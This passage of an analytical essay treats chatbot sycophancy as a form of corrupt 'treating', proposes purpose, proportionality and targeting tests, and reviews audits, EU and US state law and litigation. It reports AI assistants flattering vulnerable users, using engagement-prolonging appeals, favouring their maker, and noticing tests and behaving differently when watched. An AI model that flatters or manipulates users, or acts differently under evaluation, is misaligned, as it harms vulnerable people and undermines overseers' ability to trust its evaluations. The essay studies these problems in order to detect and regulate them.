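Isolated people may also be harmed more. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study that linked heavy use and frequent self-disclosure to lower well-being, particularly among people without support offline. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a cycle in which people turn to a companion because they are lonely, and continued use isolates them further.

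*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that continued companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. People whose lives are going badly may also see their friends less and turn to a companion for that reason, so the survey can't show which came first.

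Surveys of this kind suggest who is susceptible, but they can't show whether an assistant treats those people differently. That requires comparing its replies to them with its replies to other users, as Li and colleagues did for loneliness. Providers could do the same for children. Georgetown Law's list of questions for companies includes what testing they have done on how sycophantic replies affect children and teenagers, and what steps they take to identify users at high risk.

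### A measure of targeting

Targeting can be measured as a difference in excess, where $E$ is again the accommodation given minus the accommodation warranted:

$$T_{\text{who}}=E_{\text{susceptible users}}-E_{\text{other users}}$$

$$T_{\text{when}}=E_{\text{decision moments}}-E_{\text{other moments}}$$

Suppose two users ask about the same dog biscuit plan, which experts would give 4 out of 10. One has recently lost her husband, and earlier conversations show that praise sways her easily. The table also scores the comfort each user gets, on the same scale.

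| | Warranted | Given | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort for the bereaved user | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Comfort for the other user | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mark for the bereaved user's plan | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Mark for the other user's plan | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The bereaved user gets far more comfort, but no more than she needs, so $T_{\text{who}}$ for comfort is zero. For the mark it is 3 − 1, or 2 points, because the assistant is too generous to both users but more so to the one who is easier to sway.

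Averages over all users hide this. If susceptible users made up 2% of the total, the average excess would be

$$0.02\times3+0.98\times1=1.04$$

compared with 1.00 if the assistant treated everyone alike. If the excess had a standard deviation of 2 points, a test of 1,000 random conversations would have a margin of error of about 0.12 and would miss the difference entirely. With 100 conversations from each group, the margin of error on $T_{\text{who}}$ would be about 0.55, so a gap of 2 points would be obvious. This is probably much of the reason why the public tests missed the targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

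Excessive flattery of vulnerable users isn't enough to establish targeting. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages to people caught in delusional spirals. That is alarming, but without the figure for ordinary users, it doesn't show whether the chatbots singled these people out.

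The tester also needs to identify susceptible users without looking at who gets flattered, or the argument becomes circular. A provider could give a random half of its users a more flattering version for a week and see which kinds of users raise their ratings most. It could then check how much its normal assistant flatters those kinds of users. Outside testers could write pairs of user profiles that differ in one line, such as whether the user tends to reward praise or criticism. A fair assistant might adjust its tone in response to that line but would give the same mark.

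The calculation is often simpler for decision moments. The plan deserves a 4 whether or not the user is about to cancel, so the warranted mark drops out. If the provider gains from the decision, $T_{\text{when}}$ then equals $D$, the measure proposed for the purpose test.

### Good care is targeted too

A rule against treating vulnerable people differently would condemn doctors for spending most of their time on the sickest patients, and good teachers for encouraging the pupil who is about to give up. Victorian judges saw this problem too. On nomination night at Tamworth, a candidate visited a tenant's cottage to canvass him and found the tenant's wife in pain and about to give birth, with rain coming through the roof. He had his companion give her five shillings. Mr Justice Willes thought this was natural charity and not corrupt, even though it happened during a canvass.

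The measure allows for such cases by subtracting what is warranted, as it does with the bereaved user's comfort, but people will disagree about what is warranted. Someone in acute distress may be better off not hearing tonight that a quarrel was their fault. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models withheld criticism from distressed users. Some of this withholding may have been good care, though the researchers' method classifies all of it as sycophancy.

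Care can't be the whole explanation, because the models also withheld criticism from joyful users, who could presumably have taken it. Loneliness isn't a good reason for silence either. A lonely person who has treated a friend badly needs to know it more than most, since that friend may be one of very few. If the moment seems wrong, an assistant can postpone the criticism, but a tester should then check that the assistant eventually gives it.

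Bowen's answer at Wigan was to leave charity to people who were not standing for election. An assistant can't leave a crying user for someone else to comfort, but its provider could remove the reward for comforting them by excluding ratings and return visits from such conversations when it trains models and chooses between them. Williams and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful even then, because their filters removed many bad examples and the model still learned from the borderline ones that were left.

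It would be a mistake for a provider to lower $T_{\text{who}}$ by making its assistant colder to lonely people. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites experimental work in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. An assistant can keep lonely users company as long as it judges their plans as it would anyone else's and lets them leave when they say goodbye.

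## Checking the tests on hard cases

An assistant passes all three tests if it comforts a lonely user and assesses her business plan fairly, but fails all three if it gives the plan a higher mark whenever she is about to rate the assistant. Most real cases are less clear-cut, as these five show.

| Case | Purpose | Proportionality | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner's poem gets gentle praise | Passes | Passes if the verdict is accurate | Passes, because beginners need encouragement |
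| A user asks for flattery | Passes, because the user wants it | Depends on whether the request changes what is warranted | Doubtful, because the user may be easy to sway |
| OpenAI brings back GPT-4o after protests | Mixed | Fails if the model still flatters too much | Doubtful |
| An assistant praises a plan, then recommends an advertiser's product | Probably fails | Can pass | Fails if the praise increases before a recommendation |
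| Every answer ends with an offer of more help | Unclear | Passes for one offer, may fail for thousands | Passes |

The tests can give different results without any of them being wrong. A provider that fails the proportionality test has a fault to fix, and if it also fails the purpose test, it has a reason not to fix it.

### A beginner's poem

A beginning poet shows an assistant a poem that experienced readers would give 4 out of 10. The assistant praises the image of frost on a bus window, says the rhymes in the last verse sound forced, and suggests a way to rework them. It is kinder than it would be to a published poet because the beginner needs that kindness, but its assessment is accurate. If it also said the poem was ready to publish, it would fail the proportionality test.

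It is harder to tell whether a user's inexperience is the reason an assistant is kind. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini the feedback test that Sharma and colleagues had used, in which the user adds a remark about the work. Leaving out ties, the ordinary version's comments became warmer 80% of the time when the user added "I wrote", 95% of the time with "I really like", and 2% of the time with "I really dislike". A good teacher would do almost the opposite and be gentlest with a pupil who hated her own poem.

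The experiment didn't combine these remarks, so a user who disliked a poem might not have written it. A tester could submit the same poem twice, once as a proud beginner and once as a discouraged one. If only the proud beginner got praise, the assistant would be echoing the user's opinion rather than encouraging a beginner.

### Users who ask for flattery

Suppose a user has an interview in ten minutes and asks the assistant to say something flattering. The praise passes the purpose test because the user asked for it. The proportionality test barely applies, because both sides know that this is a pep talk and not an assessment. But if someone asks to hear that the dog biscuit plan is brilliant and then borrows money because of the answer, they are relying on the praise as an assessment. An assistant could give the pep talk and still mention the postage once.

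The targeting test is harder to pass, since people who ask for praise are presumably among the easiest to sway with it. The user's consent seems the obvious way to settle the conflict.

Election law gives consent very little weight. An elector who corruptly accepts a treat is guilty along with the host, which makes sense because the other voters never agreed to it. Consent should count for much more when a user asks for flattery about a business plan, because the plan is mostly the user's own affair. But consent is no longer enough when the user gives the flattering answer a thumbs-up, because that rating may help train the model that answers people who never asked for flattery. A provider could grant the user's request but leave the rating out of its training data.

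Asking for flattery probably doesn't protect anyone from its effects either, since even explicit warnings did little in the experiment with banners.

### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a companion or a writing partner. Within days, the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users who liked the model protested again.

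The protests show that people valued the model, but not what they valued about it. GPT-4o had a warm manner, a recognisable way of writing and a habit of unearned praise, and a user might have missed any of these. Popularity doesn't show whether something is a corrupt inducement, since the suppers at Hexham were presumably popular and people would also protest if a good pub closed. OpenAI could have found out more by offering the protesters two new versions, both as warm as GPT-4o, only one of which gave accurate verdicts. If they were happy with the accurate one, they had missed the warmth rather than the flattery.

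A company seeking return visits would have little reason to remove a model that customers love, so OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is some evidence of a better motive, although companies also retire models to save computing power. Bringing the model back for subscribers both gave users what they wanted and helped OpenAI's income. We can't tell which motive was decisive, because either could have led to the same decision. By the time of the final retirement, far fewer people were choosing the model, so OpenAI had less to lose by retiring it.

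The protests don't affect the proportionality test, because a model's popularity doesn't change how much praise a business plan deserves. The targeting test raises a different worry, because once GPT-4o was optional, its users were largely the people most attached to it. They chose to use it, so OpenAI wasn't aiming flattery at them, but it knew who they were and could have checked how the model was responding to them.

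### Praise before an advertisement

Suppose an assistant calls the biscuit plan excellent, then recommends a company that builds online shops and has paid for the mention. Of the five cases, this one most resembles treating, because the user gets something pleasant just before a particular choice from which the provider gains. But the proportionality test can miss it, because the praise might be deserved and still put the user in a mood to buy.

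A tester could check what the assistant leaves out. A company that builds online shops gains if the assistant doesn't mention postage, while a courier firm gains if it does. If the assistant gave different warnings about the same plan depending on the sponsor, the sponsor would be influencing its assessment of the plan as well as its recommendation.

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the answers said. A labelled advertisement is easier to defend than a recommendation in the answer, because the user can discount it. But a company could keep these promises in every conversation and still choose between versions of its assistant by how much advertising revenue each brought in. It might then end up with an assistant whose praise makes people spend money.

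There is some evidence of commercial bias without a sponsor. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models questions such as which chatbot is best. On average, 29% of the answers favoured the model's own maker or its products, with rates ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. The abstract says that some models are "explicitly designed" to do this, but the answers alone can't show that anyone designed the bias, because a model's training data may have contained more about its maker than about competitors.

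### An offer at the end of every answer

A single offer to draft a letter to investors is trivial and often useful. An assistant that ends every answer to every user with such an offer passes the targeting test, but passing proves little about its purpose.

A tester could ask people to judge whether each offer of further help would be useful to the user, without telling them the purpose of the test. If the assistant made as many offers after finishing a task as it did while work remained, the user's need for help would not explain them. The provider's records might explain them if they showed that the provider had kept the offers because they lengthened conversations.

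*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models for messages that invite the user to continue or come back. Each model went through six scenarios once, and only one of the 60 conversations (1.7%) avoided such messages. A criterion that almost every assistant fails can't distinguish a pushy assistant from a polite one. The criterion may be too strict, or assistants across the industry may send too many invitations. Somebody has to decide how many are warranted before the result is useful.

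### Testing the tests

Before anyone relies on the three tests, they should try them on conversations where the answer is known. One way to get such conversations is to have people label a few hundred of them as proper or improper without seeing the test scores, which might influence them. At least two people should label each conversation, and the tester should report how far they agree beyond what luck would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

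$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of conversations on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for chance. When Kran and colleagues compared their AI judges with human annotators, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the humans on 89% of the labels for sycophancy, but kappa was only 0.27. Sycophancy was rare in their data, so two labellers who nearly always said no would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance. Of the replies that either Gemini or the humans marked as sycophantic, both marked only a fifth. The choice of judge matters a great deal, since kappa was 0.57 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.73 for GPT-4o.

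Labels can't validate the purpose test because a labeller sees the praise but not the training that produced it. Researchers could instead train paired copies of a model, with an engagement reward for only one, and give both to testers who don't know which is which.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used a similar approach to check Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model questions another and a third grades the conversation. Some of the pairs consisted of an ordinary model and a copy with its safety refusals removed. With reliable judges, the altered copy scored as more concerning on one of Petri's 38 measures in over 99% of comparisons between a random audit of each model. But the check only required one measure to work, and removing refusals is a drastic change. A slight reward for engagement would be much harder to detect, so researchers should train several pairs with progressively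 weaker rewards to find out where the purpose test stops working.

They also need to check that the tests don't just detect warmth. Du and colleagues point out that sycophancy can imitate empathy on the surface, by echoing feelings and expressing agreement. A tester could write four replies to a plan that deserves 4 out of 10:

| | Accurate verdict | Inflated verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I can see how much work went into this. The postage would wipe out the profit." | "What a wonderful idea! I wouldn't change a thing." |
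| Curt | "Unprofitable after postage." | "9/10. No changes needed." |

A good test of flattery should flag both replies in the right-hand column and neither in the left. A test that responds to warmth would instead flag both replies in the top row.

Naveed and Fain's results show that counting supportive replies can miss a difference that checking the consistency of verdicts reveals. The mildly and the extremely flattering versions of GPT-5.4-mini both scored 94.3% on the ELEPHANT benchmark's measure of validation. But when the researchers gave each version the same quarrels from both sides, the mildly flattering version cleared both parties of blame in 41% of the quarrels and the extreme one in 63%, compared with 19% for the strict version.

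### Why most flags are wrong

Even a test that passes all these checks can mislead if corrupt conversations are rare. If 200 out of 10,000 conversations are corrupt, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones will flag 180 corrupt conversations and 490 innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Innocent | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
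| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are correct. There are so many innocent conversations that the 5% flagged by mistake outnumber the corrupt ones flagged correctly. For 90% of flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

A person should therefore read a flagged conversation before condemning it, which is feasible with 670 conversations but not with 10,000. Running the same test again wouldn't help much, because whatever caused an error the first time would probably cause it again.

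The same flags are much more useful for judging a whole system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that researchers have long used for medical screening:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}=\frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.02$$

This recovers the true rate of 2%, although it doesn't identify the 200 corrupt conversations.

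The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the false-alarm rate were really 6.7%, we'd expect the same 670 flags from a system with no corrupt conversations. If a tester measured the error rates on 1,000 innocent conversations and 100 corrupt ones, the margin of error on the 2% estimate would be about 1.7 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' method, mostly from uncertainty about false alarms. With only 200 innocent conversations, the margin would be about 3.5 points, and the tester couldn't rule out that none of the system's conversations were corrupt.

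Comparing two assistants is also difficult because the test may make different mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of error rates for several models without a good reason. Suppose that 2% of conversations are corrupt for both a warm assistant and a curt one, but the false-alarm rate is 8% for the warm one and 4% for the curt one. A tester who used the average of 6% for both would conclude that the warm assistant was corrupt in 4.3% of conversations and the curt one in none. The whole difference would come from the test occasionally mistaking warmth for flattery.

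### What existing audits measure

The best-known audits check whether an assistant behaves badly, which is closest to the proportionality test. In their standard form, none of them repeats the same request while varying what the provider stands to gain.

DarkBench has 660 prompts in six categories, and three AI judges marked the answers. Sycophancy was the rarest fault, at 13%, while in 77% of answers to the user-retention prompts, the model tried to befriend the user. Both figures depend heavily on the prompts. The sycophancy prompts came from users who believed in conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as a flat Earth. A model could reject all of these and still praise a hopeless business plan. The retention prompts asked for friendship and emotional support. In one of them, a user with nobody to talk to after a bad day writes, "i could really use a friend right now". A kind answer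 might be good care, so the 77% partly measures warmth. The models tested are also long out of date.

HumaneBench, from Building Humane Technology, tests whether a model still looks after users when told not to. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes 800 scenarios covering eight principles. The organisation ran them under ordinary conditions, with instructions to put users' wellbeing first, and with instructions to disregard it. *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* (ForkLog) reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably under ordinary conditions, but 67% became harmful when told to ignore people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to put users first. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025) reports that people scored some of the answers to check the AI judges.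 The benchmark shows what an unscrupulous business could make a model do, rather than what the model's provider trained it to do.

ImpactBench, published in October 2026, is much larger. It has 809 criteria and 48,540 conversations of up to six turns each, in which Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user and GPT-5.6 Luna judges the result. The ten models avoided excessive flattery and praise in only 36.7% of the conversations that tested for it. This figure also comes from 60 conversations, so its margin of error is at least 12 points. The simulated users were persistent, and experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations thought 71% put significant or extreme pressure on the model. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* therefore warns against reading the scores as rates in ordinary use.

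The benchmark comes closest to a targeting test when it gives the same scenarios to teenagers and adults. The share of conversations in which models provided emotional support without encouraging dependence was 20 percentage points lower for teenagers. But each age group had only 30 conversations on this criterion, so the gap is six conversations. Across all the criteria for harmful behaviour, models did slightly better with teenagers.

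The choice of judge is a weakness because GPT-5.6 Luna judged its own conversations, and the two models with the best overall scores were Luna and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Nobody has shown that Luna favoured itself, but Kran and colleagues noticed that a Gemini judge was lenient towards Gemini models on brand bias, so this needs checking. On four criteria that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues adapted from HumaneBench, Luna agreed with the majority of outside experts 83% of the time (kappa 0.67). Pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion.

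Petri is a tool for building audits rather than a fixed set of questions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) explains that an auditor model receives an instruction, invents a scenario to match it, and simulates the user and any software the target model needs. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 181 such instructions. Two auditors ran each instruction, and judge models from three companies scored every conversation, giving 1,086 scores for each target model. Using several companies' judges makes it less likely that one model's bias decides the result.

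Anthropic cautions that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behaviour. This matters less for the purpose and targeting tests, which look for differences. But *Audit tools of the trade* reports that the background information an auditor receives can affect the behaviour it brings out. Anyone using Petri to compare an assistant's replies before and after a user mentions cancelling would therefore need to give the auditor the same information both times.

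### Assistants that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may flatter less than it does with real users. Anthropic rewrote Petri's instructions to make its scenarios more convincing, and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. These changes roughly halved the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test. The researchers measured this by what the models wrote in their reasoning, so they would have missed any model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

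Making tests more realistic doesn't always change the results. In another Anthropic project, auditors used real system prompts and code in tests of whether models cheat on their tasks. A judge comparing each test with a real conversation mistook the test for the real one 33% of the time, up from 5%, but the models cheated about as often as before. The results may differ for flattery. Tests could also overstate misbehavior, since, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note, some models misbehave even when they know they are being tested, as if performing.

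In the purpose test, the user's remark about rating the assistant may reveal that the scenario is a test. Testers can remove clues that come from careless staging, such as a user who talks like a robot, but they can't remove this remark because it is part of the experiment. Making the stake less conspicuous would help. In May 2026 Anthropic announced an addition to Petri that runs tests with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software. If that prompt already included the date when a user's subscription expires, a tester could change only the date.

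### Too cold, or too contrary

A provider could pass a badly designed test by making its assistant contradict every user. All the users in DarkBench's sycophancy prompts are mistaken, so a model that always disagreed would get a perfect score. Half of the plans in a test of flattery should therefore be good, so that an assistant that rejected all of them would be wrong half the time.

Averages can hide the same fault. In the earlier example, an assistant moved its rating from +1 to −1 for a user who said −5. If it also moved to −1 for a user who said +5, its average sycophancy on that measure would be zero, even though neither user had given it a reason to change its rating. Zhou and colleagues count movement away from the user as a separate kind of instability, and testers should report it alongside sycophancy.

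Coldness also has drawbacks. Naveed and Fain instructed the strict version of GPT-5.4-mini to be respectful, but users still found it less respectful than the other versions. They also worked harder with it for no better result. People who used it to revise an email added about 15 words, compared with 7 for those who used the mildly flattering version. Users who have to work harder and feel less respected may well switch to an assistant that flatters them.

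An audit can discourage this by crediting helpful behaviour as well as penalising harmful behaviour, as ImpactBench does. The ten models it tested ranked in almost the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The scores cover hundreds of behaviours besides flattery and come from a single judge, but they provide no evidence that an assistant has to become less supportive to do less harm.

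## Rules that need no proof of motive

Bribery and treating both depend on the giver's motive, which a court can usually only infer. In the 1883 Act, Parliament added a class of offence, the *illegal practice*, that required no corrupt motive. An honest candidate could commit one just by paying for something the Act prohibited.

### Cabs, bands and banners

Jelf's edition of the Act sets out the main prohibitions. Nobody could promote a candidate's election by paying for:

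- journeys to the poll, by carriage or by rail;
- bands, torches, flags, banners, ribbons or "other marks of distinction";
- more committee rooms than the Act allowed;
- workers in any job that the Act didn't list.

Candidates also had to keep their total spending within a limit. In 1884 Parliament set a similar limit for council elections, which Mattinson and Macaskie give as £25, plus threepence for each elector above 500. In a ward with 2,500 electors the limit was £50, and anyone with the bills could check whether a candidate had exceeded it.

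These rules still depended partly on the payer's state of mind. The payment had to be for promoting the election, and for some offences the payer had to act knowingly. But an election agent who orders banners can hardly deny either, though he can always deny that he meant to corrupt anyone.

At Barrow-in-Furness, campaign workers got a sandwich, a pork pie and a cup of coffee on polling day. On a charge of treating, the judges would have had to decide whether somebody gave the food to sway votes. Under the new rules, they only had to decide that refreshments counted as payment, which meant the workers had been illegally employed.

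Parliament banned paying for election banners, even though a banner doesn't corrupt anyone. In the Stepney case of 1892, the candidate's side had hung strips of canvas reading "Isaacson for Stepney" across the streets. Mr Justice Cave thought the ban was meant to stop candidates wasting money, and to stop a man "gaining a false show of popularity" by spending it on flags. He rejected the theory that Parliament wanted to prevent fights between rival supporters, because a banner provokes people just as much when a volunteer pays for it, and the Act didn't ban those. So besides avoiding the problem of proof, the rules dealt with a harm that even an honest candidate could do by making support look larger than it was.

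Judges still had to interpret flat rules. At Walsall, the member lost his seat because his election agent had paid for cards with the member's portrait, which supporters wore in their hats. In East Clare, supporters also wore printed cards in their hats, but nobody had made the cards for that purpose, and the member kept his seat. The East Clare judge said people thought the Walsall decision had gone to "the extreme verge of the law and of common sense".

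Parliament also let courts excuse an illegal practice under section 23 if it arose from inadvertence, accidental miscalculation or something similar and the person had acted in good faith. Motive still mattered, but only as an excuse that the candidate had to prove. Courts excused the Stepney banners on this ground but not the Walsall hat cards. Mattinson and Macaskie warned candidates not to spend recklessly in the hope of being forgiven.

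### Answering for the crew

A candidate could lose his seat if any of his agents committed certain illegal practices, such as paying for cabs. For others, including the banners, it counted only if he or his election agent was responsible.

Jelf explains the principle with a comparison that several judges had approved. A yacht owner who agrees to sail with the crew he finds on board makes them his agents for the race. If the steersman refuses to give way when he should, the owner loses the prize, however fairly he meant to sail. A candidate was in the same position, but he didn't have to answer for an agent who broke the law to betray him, or for a man who was only one of 600 names on a committee list.

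None of this made the candidate a criminal, because he could be convicted only if he was guilty himself. Jelf stresses that the law of agency that voids an election is "utterly different" from the law that decides whether a candidate can be prosecuted.

The same division would suit AI providers. A provider whose assistant won ratings by flattery could have to give up its gains, for example by discarding those ratings or withdrawing the model, even if no one proved that the provider intended the flattery. Fines could be reserved for providers that knew about it.

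### Four rules for assistants

The table lists four proposed flat rules that would work for assistants roughly as the rules on cabs and banners worked for elections. Some laws already contain parts of these proposals.

| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training reward based on return visits | Models trained directly for engagement | Flattery learned from users' ratings | A rough sign of whether people find the product useful |
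| No appeals to stay when a user says goodbye | Guilt, pleading and hints of something left unsaid | Praise earlier in the conversation | Some harmless role-play |
| Published sycophancy scores | Assistants that flatter much more than their rivals | Flattery of a small group, or of a kind the test omits | Money for testing, and models tuned to the test |
| Advice kept separate from advertising | Paid recommendations presented as advice | Praise that puts users in the mood to buy | Income that may pay for free access |

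A ban on training rewards has an obvious gap, because a company can still use return visits to choose between finished versions. Suppose it builds eight versions whose rates of flattery vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the correlation between flattery and return visits is 0.5. The highest of eight values is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the version with the most return visits would flatter more than the average version by about

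$$0.5\times1.42\times5\approx3.6\text{ points}$$

If each new set of versions started from the last winner and varied as much as the set before, six launches would add about 21 points, even if return visits were never used in training. So the rule would also have to cover how a company chooses between versions. That would cost more, since the company would need another way to learn whether people liked an update.

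The farewell rule is the easiest to check, because an outsider can say goodbye to an assistant and read the reply. It needs one exception. If a user's goodbye suggests they may be about to harm themselves, the assistant ought to try to keep them talking.

A rule on scores would have to name the test and the judge, because the two AI judges behind the Pander Score often gave the same model quite different marks. If the law set a maximum score, which assistants were legal might depend on the choice of judge. Publishing the scores without setting a maximum avoids this problem, but relies on customers to care about them.

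The advertising rule would turn promises like the one OpenAI made in January 2026 into obligations. It would be fairly easy to enforce against a sponsored sentence in an answer, but much harder against a company that chose the version with the highest advertising revenue.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act already prohibits some manipulation whether or not anyone intended it. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025, break Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions. All of them must hold:

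1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides differently.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

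The word "purposefully" seems to bring motive back in, but the Commission doesn't read it that way. It says a system may learn manipulative techniques, whatever its provider intended, because training on human feedback can be "gamed". That is close to a description of how assistants learn to flatter. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions, much as the 1883 Act excused a candidate who had taken all reasonable means to prevent treating. (The guidelines don't bind the courts.)

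A provider can break Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act without meaning to influence anyone, whereas the offence of treating requires an intent to win votes. But Article 5(1)(a) also requires significant harm, which treating doesn't. A host who gives a supper to win votes is guilty even if nobody changes their vote. The Act doesn't prohibit flattery that only wins a company a thumbs-up and a return visit.

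The harm must also be significant for each person. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but says that the individual effects should always be material. Slightly worse decisions by a million users probably wouldn't qualify, but the harm to someone who remortgaged a house to sell dog biscuits might, if the assistant's praise counted as a deceptive technique. The missing postage wouldn't necessarily defeat that argument. The Commission notes that under EU consumer law, which it uses as a guide, even accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the customer's decision. Consumer law also doesn't require significant harm, so it may be more useful against ordinary flattery.

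Optimising for engagement is not banned in itself. The Commission's examples of prohibited systems include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. Its lawful examples include a companion designed to be appealing that increases engagement but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

Article 5(1)(b) resembles the targeting test. It prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It has the same conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm, but doesn't require that the system impair people's ability to make an informed decision, since these people may be less able to make one. In one example, which comes close to treating with praise, an AI toy gives a child digital rewards and virtual praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as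 climbing the furniture.

Loneliness is not on the list. The Commission explains that it isn't a specific social or economic situation because anyone may experience it. Lonely adults, the group researchers worry about most after children, therefore have only the general rule in Article 5(1)(a), which may cover the exploitation of loneliness.

A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. A flat rule with small penalties, like the £100 fines of 1883, could reasonably be broader.

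### Companion chatbots in three American states

California came close to a flat rule on engagement. *SB 243*, a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a requirement that operators of companion chatbots take reasonable steps to stop them from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill. The summary in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) still mentioned strategies for maximising engagement on 3 July, but by 4 September it described a bill about disclosure. The Decoder reports that supporters called the final text a compromise between what was technically feasible and meaningful protection.

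As enacted, SB 243 requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Both aims are sensible, but disclosure is a poor replacement for the rule on engagement. In the experiment with warning banners, telling people only that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference.

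Oregon and Washington went further in 2026. The table draws mainly on Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*.

| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| When the rules for minors apply | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator knows or has reason to believe it | Operator knows it, or the chatbot is directed at minors |
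| Reminders to minors that the chatbot is AI | Every three hours | Every three hours | Every hour |
| Limits on keeping minors talking | Reminders to take a break | Reminders to take a break; no feigned distress when they want to leave | No manipulative ways of prolonging an emotional relationship |

Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes Oregon's ban on feigned distress, which applies the farewell rule only to minors. De Freitas and colleagues' results suggest that the ban leaves a gap, because the appeal that kept adults talking longest was a hint at something left unsaid, which involves no distress.

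Washington's law may contain the nearest thing to a ban on treating by chatbot. The version the House passed, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent listed techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. These include feigned loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave, prompts to come back for companionship, and "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use".

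That phrase combines all three tests. "Excessive" concerns proportionality, "designed to" concerns purpose, and covering only minors is a form of targeting. The rule therefore requires much more judgment than it appears to. A court would have to decide how much praise a 14-year-old's poem deserved, and then why the chatbot gave more. The rule on feigned distress is much easier to apply, because there is no good reason to tell a child that the chatbot will be lonely.

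Gluck notes that California's and Washington's laws might cover tutors and general assistants as well as companion apps, because their definitions depend on what a chatbot can do. Oregon's narrower definition covers only systems that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal conversation.

### Flattery as a defective product

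American plaintiffs have tried to fit sycophancy into older law, mainly by calling it a product defect. It could also count as a deceptive practice. Neither approach requires proof that the company meant to manipulate anyone, although plaintiffs may allege that as well.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in California in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI deliberately gave GPT-4o features that foster dependence, including memory, human-like empathy and heightened sycophancy, and that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. Senator Padilla's office cited the case in a press release about SB 243, which he sponsored.

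OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two sides therefore dispute causation as well as design. Even if a court agreed that sycophancy was a defect, the family would have to show that it contributed to Adam's death.

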